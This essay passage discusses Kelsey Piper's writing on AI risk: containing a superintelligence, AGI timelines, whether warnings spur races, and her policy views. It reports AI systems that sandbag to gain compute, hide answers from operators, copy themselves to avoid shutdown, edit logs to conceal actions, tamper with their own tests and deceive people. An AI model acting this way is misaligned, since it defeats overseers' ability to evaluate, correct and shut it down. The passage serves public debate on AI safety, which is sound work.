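Piper replied in the Vox article that a clever enough system would expect its operators to try to turn it off. It would give them the answers least likely to alarm them. If it couldn't, it might act less capable than it was so that they would give it more computing power and data. By the time they wanted to turn it off, there might be copies on other computers. She thought that giving any AI internet access was probably a terrible idea and that people would do it anyway, because the least cautious developer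 sets the level of risk for everyone.

In her 2025 review, she drew on parenthood to argue that people planning to contain a superintelligence would be in the position of small children trying to outwit their parents. Small children who try to deceive their parents do not know which clues give them away, such as a pool of superglue on the floor and more of it on a five-year-old's hands. A child who plans to lock a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream has no idea what that would take. Even if security experts designed a perfect plan, she doubted that anyone would follow it, since people all over the world already copy code from AI systems and run it unsupervised on their own computers.

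The analogy works if the gap in ability is as large as she supposes, but today's systems do not have that advantage. By Piper's account in 2026, they can edit their own logs to hide what they did and tamper with the tests meant to assess them, sometimes when nobody has asked them to. In 2018 she could only predict such concealment. But we know about these cases because somebody noticed, so for now people are still catching the systems, as the parents in the analogy find the superglue. The same cases count against Chorost, because people can only punish behaviour they detect, and a system that expects punishment may hide it.

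### Is it too early to do anything useful?

In 2019 Piper divided the experts she had read into two camps. One thought the problem was important and people should be working on it. The other thought general AI was so far off, and so little was known about it, that work on the problem would make no progress. Neither camp denied that there was a problem. Even Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic, accepted that researchers should design precautions against a risk he considered very unlikely and very distant.

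On how far off general AI might be, she argued in the Vox article that a lack of computing power had held AI back for most of its history. Many methods that had seemed useless worked well once researchers could run them on faster machines, and the cost of computing was still falling about tenfold every ten years. She also quoted Stuart Russell on how experts can misjudge their own field. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that confident denials can be wrong, but it doesn't help predict when general AI will arrive.

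Her argument about computing power has held up well. In 2018 she listed reading a book and retaining an understanding of its concepts among the things AI could not do, and chatbots now do this routinely. By 2025 Piper, who cannot program, had asked an AI to modify a computer game for her, and the modification worked the first time. Forecasts of AI progress have been much less steady than the progress itself. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how forecasts of the time until AGI shortened sharply early in 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and by the end of the year were longer than before those models appeared. That December, Piper wrote in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025) that AI was not slowing down.

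She had a weaker answer to the second camp. The article said that around 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and compared this to a situation in which almost all climate researchers managed current droughts and famines while only a few planned for the future. It described research agendas at MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and disclosed that Piper had given money to MIRI in 2017 and 2018. But these agendas were plans rather than results, so su3su2u1 could still have asked what the money had achieved. In 2025 Piper wrote that people understood much more about how AI might be dangerous than they had five years earlier, partly from cases in which AI systems had tried to deceive them. Those cases required models that did not exist in 2018, so the sceptics were partly right that some of the work had to wait. The value of the earlier work depends on how much it helped to train the people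 who did the later work, which is hard to measure.

### Could the warning start a race?

Wiblin asked Piper whether alarm about AI might encourage companies and countries to compete for it, though he thought Vox had little influence. She replied that she tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible". Calling it the most powerful thing that will ever happen, the technology that will end death and colonise the galaxy, gives ambitious people a reason to want it first. Piper wrote instead about systems that nobody can reliably control and that would benefit no one, including their creators. Her modest aim was that when somebody decided to work on AI safety, their friends would have heard of it and approve, rather than think of "that weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing".

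This was a sensible way to write, but others had been telling the more exciting story for years. In her 2025 review, Piper acknowledged that some of the people Yudkowsky persuaded of AI's importance were now working to build it, and that company leaders "drank deeply" from his and others' writings of the early 2000s. So the danger Wiblin described was real, even if nothing suggests her Vox article contributed to it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a different harm from alarm. He thinks some of the least sensible voices dominated in 2023 and 2024 and provoked a backlash, after which politicians turned from AI's risks to its opportunities.

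### What Piper wants now

Piper has changed her mind more about what to do than about the danger. In 2018 she mainly wanted more research, and remarked on how little policy there was. In 2022 she reported, in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*, that the people closest to the technology had grown more frightened. By 2025 she wanted governments to ban companies from building superintelligence. She wrote that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, nobody would be reassured to hear that the company was probably overselling it.

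She still disagrees with Yudkowsky about a good deal. He and Soares want a worldwide ban, which countries would enforce as they do nuclear nonproliferation treaties. Piper supports working with other countries to stop superintelligence, but she doubts that the world will give up what AI promises without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable. She counts herself among the "unbearable centrists" Yudkowsky is tired of, who want to study AI as it becomes more powerful and find out which frightening predictions are true. He answers that if a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it before you run the tests.

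In 2025, Piper guessed that the projects then under way would produce systems that were superintelligent in some respects but far from it in general. She accepted that everyone would die if somebody built a generally superintelligent system, but she bet that nobody would succeed. A year later she wrote about laboratories that planned to have AI do most of the work of building better AI.
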